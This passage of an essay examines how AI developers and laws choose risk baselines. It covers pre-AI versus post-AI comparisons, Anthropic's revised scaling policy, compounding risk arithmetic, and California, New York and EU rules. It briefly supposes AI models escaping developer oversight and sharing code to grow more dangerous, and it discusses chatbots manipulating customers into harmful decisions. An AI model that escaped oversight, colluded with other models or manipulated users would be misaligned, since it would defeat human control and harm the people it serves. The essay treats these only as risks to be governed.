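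Loss of control, in which an AI escapes its developer's oversight, is similar. If two models each have an independent 1% risk of escaping, the risk that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double the risk from one model. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

They also worry that standards will erode. One irresponsible company could cause all its competitors to drop their safeguards at once, or many small reductions could add up unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

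Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a miner who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the miner, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company that had installed a safeguard and later removed it would have an even weaker defense, because it could hardly claim that it had no way to foresee the danger.

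The companies' argument is strongest when the risk is deliberate misuse and a better model is free to download and easy to run. The clauses in the table apply much more broadly.

### Anthropic's current policy

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

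Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but stronger security, meant to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, is now mostly a recommendation.

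Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals fell short. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal changes what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are. Under the old policy, it had to keep its safeguards at full strength unless it had evidence that a competitor was lax. Under the new one, it has a duty to match its competitors' safety only if it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level has contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know this. Its duty to delay when it is ahead likewise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Both duties apply only to models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically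 speed up AI progress.

One commitment has a lower bar. Anthropic promises a serious effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at similar cost. Comparisons with competitors can therefore raise standards as well as lower them.

Other parts of the policy use different baselines. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists if the best AI models available were those of 2023. This is effectively a pre-AI baseline, and it stays the same when rivals release new models.

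The threshold for automated AI research uses a historical baseline. To cross it, AI progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Anthropic clarified in July that this excludes cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown. Suppose a measure of AI capability used to grow ninefold each year and would now grow only threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep growth at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since it would take two years of threefold growth to match one year of ninefold growth, but the threshold isn't crossed. The historical baseline suits the policy's purpose of detecting runaway acceleration, but it would be the wrong way to measure how much AI contributes to research.

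Anthropic also reports absolute risk. Every three to six months it must publish its estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards, and say so if that risk is high, even when its own contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

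None of this forces Anthropic to stop. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that it had dropped its pause commitment, since a report of unacceptable risk will attract much less attention than a halt. They came to prefer the new policy because the old exception gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Their preference is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, but the reports are mostly self-assessments, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

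### How small increases add up

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines*, by Alaga and Chen, found that developers were inconsistent in stating which kind of baseline they used. Alaga and Chen warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total becomes unacceptable. The arithmetic is like compound interest. If each release adds 10% to the risk that existed before it, then after n releases

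risk = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Risk, if it started at 1 | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 1.21 | 10% | 21% |
| 5th | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |

If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 10%, the risk ends at 2.6 times its starting level. Under a rule that no release may add more than 10%, all ten pass with a post-AI baseline, which includes the risk added by earlier releases. With a pre-AI baseline, the second release fails because the total increase has reached 21%. A company could also avoid the post-AI limit by replacing one release that would raise the risk by 61% with five successive versions that each raise it by 10%.

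*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to developers judging each open model against their own previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope". The objection is especially strong for open models because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones.

Real releases won't all add 10%, and defences may improve between them. The calculation shows how a limit can fail, but judging how dangerous the result is requires knowing the starting risk.

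A different calculation shows how a small marginal risk can coexist with an enormous total. Imagine several developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever gets there first determines the outcome, each is equally likely to be first, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. With n developers, the chance of disaster is

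(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Any of the three can truthfully say that dropping out would reduce the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. Their three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, so about 81 of the 89 points aren't counted in anyone's figure. If all three agreed to stop, the risk would fall by the full 89 points.

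The probabilities are invented, and the result depends on what the third developer is like. If its arrival makes everyone hurry, and the chance of a safe AI falls from 10% to 5% for all three, the third developer adds 7.8 points to the total risk instead of 2.9. If it is far more careful than the others and has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, the total risk falls from 86.4% to about 76%. This is essentially Anthropic's argument for staying in the race. With these numbers, a third developer reduces the risk only if its own chance of success is above about 19%, nearly twice that of its rivals. A developer's belief that it is more careful than its rivals is weak evidence that it is, because they may believe the same about themselves.

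### Reporting both baselines and setting a cap

Companies could report the risk against both baselines, and a government could also limit the total. An invented case shows what each figure would contribute:

| Situation | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| With the tools of 2023 | 1.0% |
| With today's models | 2.4% |
| With today's models and the new one | 2.5% |

The new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the post-AI baseline, which is the increase a company would prevent by withholding it. AI as a whole, including the new model, has added a cumulative 1.5 points to the pre-AI baseline. Neither figure is enough to judge whether 2.5% is tolerable, which requires an absolute limit.

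If the limit were 2%, the world would have exceeded it before the new model arrived. Blocking that model would bring the risk down only to 2.4%, and its developer could fairly complain about paying for everyone else's releases. A regulator could instead require better safeguards on all models, old and new. Cutting the AI contribution by a third would bring the total down to 2%. No single company could do this, so a cap on total risk has to come from a government or an industry-wide agreement. (Open models already in circulation would be beyond the reach of either.)

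A cap also has weaknesses. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe from a 2.5% one. A generous cap could also let a single release raise the risk from 1% to 1.9%, a jump that would show up in a post-AI comparison. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, established industries usually base their limits on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, while AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how likely harm is. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe hasn't become significantly more likely. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide which arguments are strong, and Anthropic suggests that outside bodies do it.

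The pre-AI figure is also getting harder to measure because few people now work without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates it from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, then adds the effect of language models. This method doesn't require a control group working without AI, but the estimate will be uncertain where past attacks are rare.

A baseline could also include models that rivals are expected to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's 2025 clause had this flaw because it covered a rival that was only "on track" to pass a threshold. Counting only models that people can already use would avoid this problem.

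On balance, companies should publish both comparisons, because they could otherwise choose whichever one makes a model look better. The cap on total risk matters more, and governments should set it even if their first attempts are crude, because a company competing with rivals is badly placed to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Public information in American law

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the laws don't simply copy the companies' baselines.

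California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these partly in absolute terms, as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The baseline for information is therefore what the public can get without such models, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

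SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a weaker version of this exclusion. It excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than "covered" models, which were limited to very large and expensive ones. Smaller AI models could apparently have counted as other sources, so the baseline could have risen as they improved.

The words "substantially similar form" in SB 53 will probably matter most in a dispute. A model might combine 50 public facts from 50 scientific papers into one clear set of instructions that was not itself public. If a court looked at each fact separately, the exclusion would cover most of what a model can do for a novice. Looking at the finished instructions seems closer to the purpose of the law, because finding and combining information is a large part of how AI helps. The exclusion may also widen over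 time as people post chatbots' answers on ordinary websites, which are arguably not foundation models.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, used a causation test. Harm that a person did with a model counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm and the misuse was foreseeable and preventable. Two companies can both be substantial factors in the same attack, so this test avoids the gap in Meta's wording. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act in December 2025 brought it much closer to California's law.

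Developers now keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI published one in May 2026 for the California law and the EU's Code of Practice, and Anthropic also handles legal requirements outside its main policy. Two risk figures from the same company may therefore use different baselines if they come from different documents.

### Manipulation and open models in EU law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The baseline is the same person's decision without the manipulation, so a company can't defend a manipulative chatbot by showing that its human sales staff manipulate customers just as much.

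A trial can estimate the minimum share of a group whose decisions a chatbot changed, although nobody can observe what any one customer would otherwise have decided. If 30% of a control group take out a ruinous loan and 50% of people who talk to a chatbot do, then at least 20 of every 50 borrowers in the chatbot group would not have borrowed without it. The ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so a regulator may be able to use such evidence. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot was manipulative and not merely persuasive.

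The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, uses other models as a baseline in one place. Commitment 6, on protecting models from theft, exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether developers may apply the same reasoning to safety measures, such as those that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The argument is weaker for safety measures because they also protect ordinary users, who won't switch to the open model.

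### The European railway rule

European transport regulation has a relative standard known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, for "globally at least as good". According to Williams and colleagues, it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Chen and colleagues propose much the same test for an organisation that wants to replace a process with AI. Britain's second aim for automated vehicles, that roads be safer than they would otherwise be, is similar.

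Both the railway rule and a post-AI baseline compare a new system with what already exists, but they have opposite effects over time. If Rₙ is the risk from the nth system, the two rules are:

railway rule: Rₙ ≤ Rₙ₋₁

10% limit with a post-AI baseline: Rₙ ≤ 1.1 × Rₙ₋₁

Under the railway rule, risk can only stay level or fall, and each improvement raises the standard for the next system. The 10% limit lets risk rise with each new system. A company that lowers its safeguards to match a careless rival departs even further from the railway rule, because its reference is the worst system in use rather than the state of the art.

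AI developers couldn't adopt the railway rule unchanged. A new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model is often added to those already in use. Ten equally safe models with separate users can cause ten times as many accidents as one, even though each passes the test. A version for AI would have to compare the total risk before and after a release, including the risk from use by any new users it attracts.

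A rule that only compares new systems with old ones needs a baseline for each risk. A hospital's AI can be judged against the nurse line it replaces, and a model's help with weapons against the help available from the internet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no such baseline. No earlier technology could escape its developer and act on its own, so the marginal risk from the first AI capable of this equals the absolute risk. The rule therefore gives no guidance on how much of that risk to accept.
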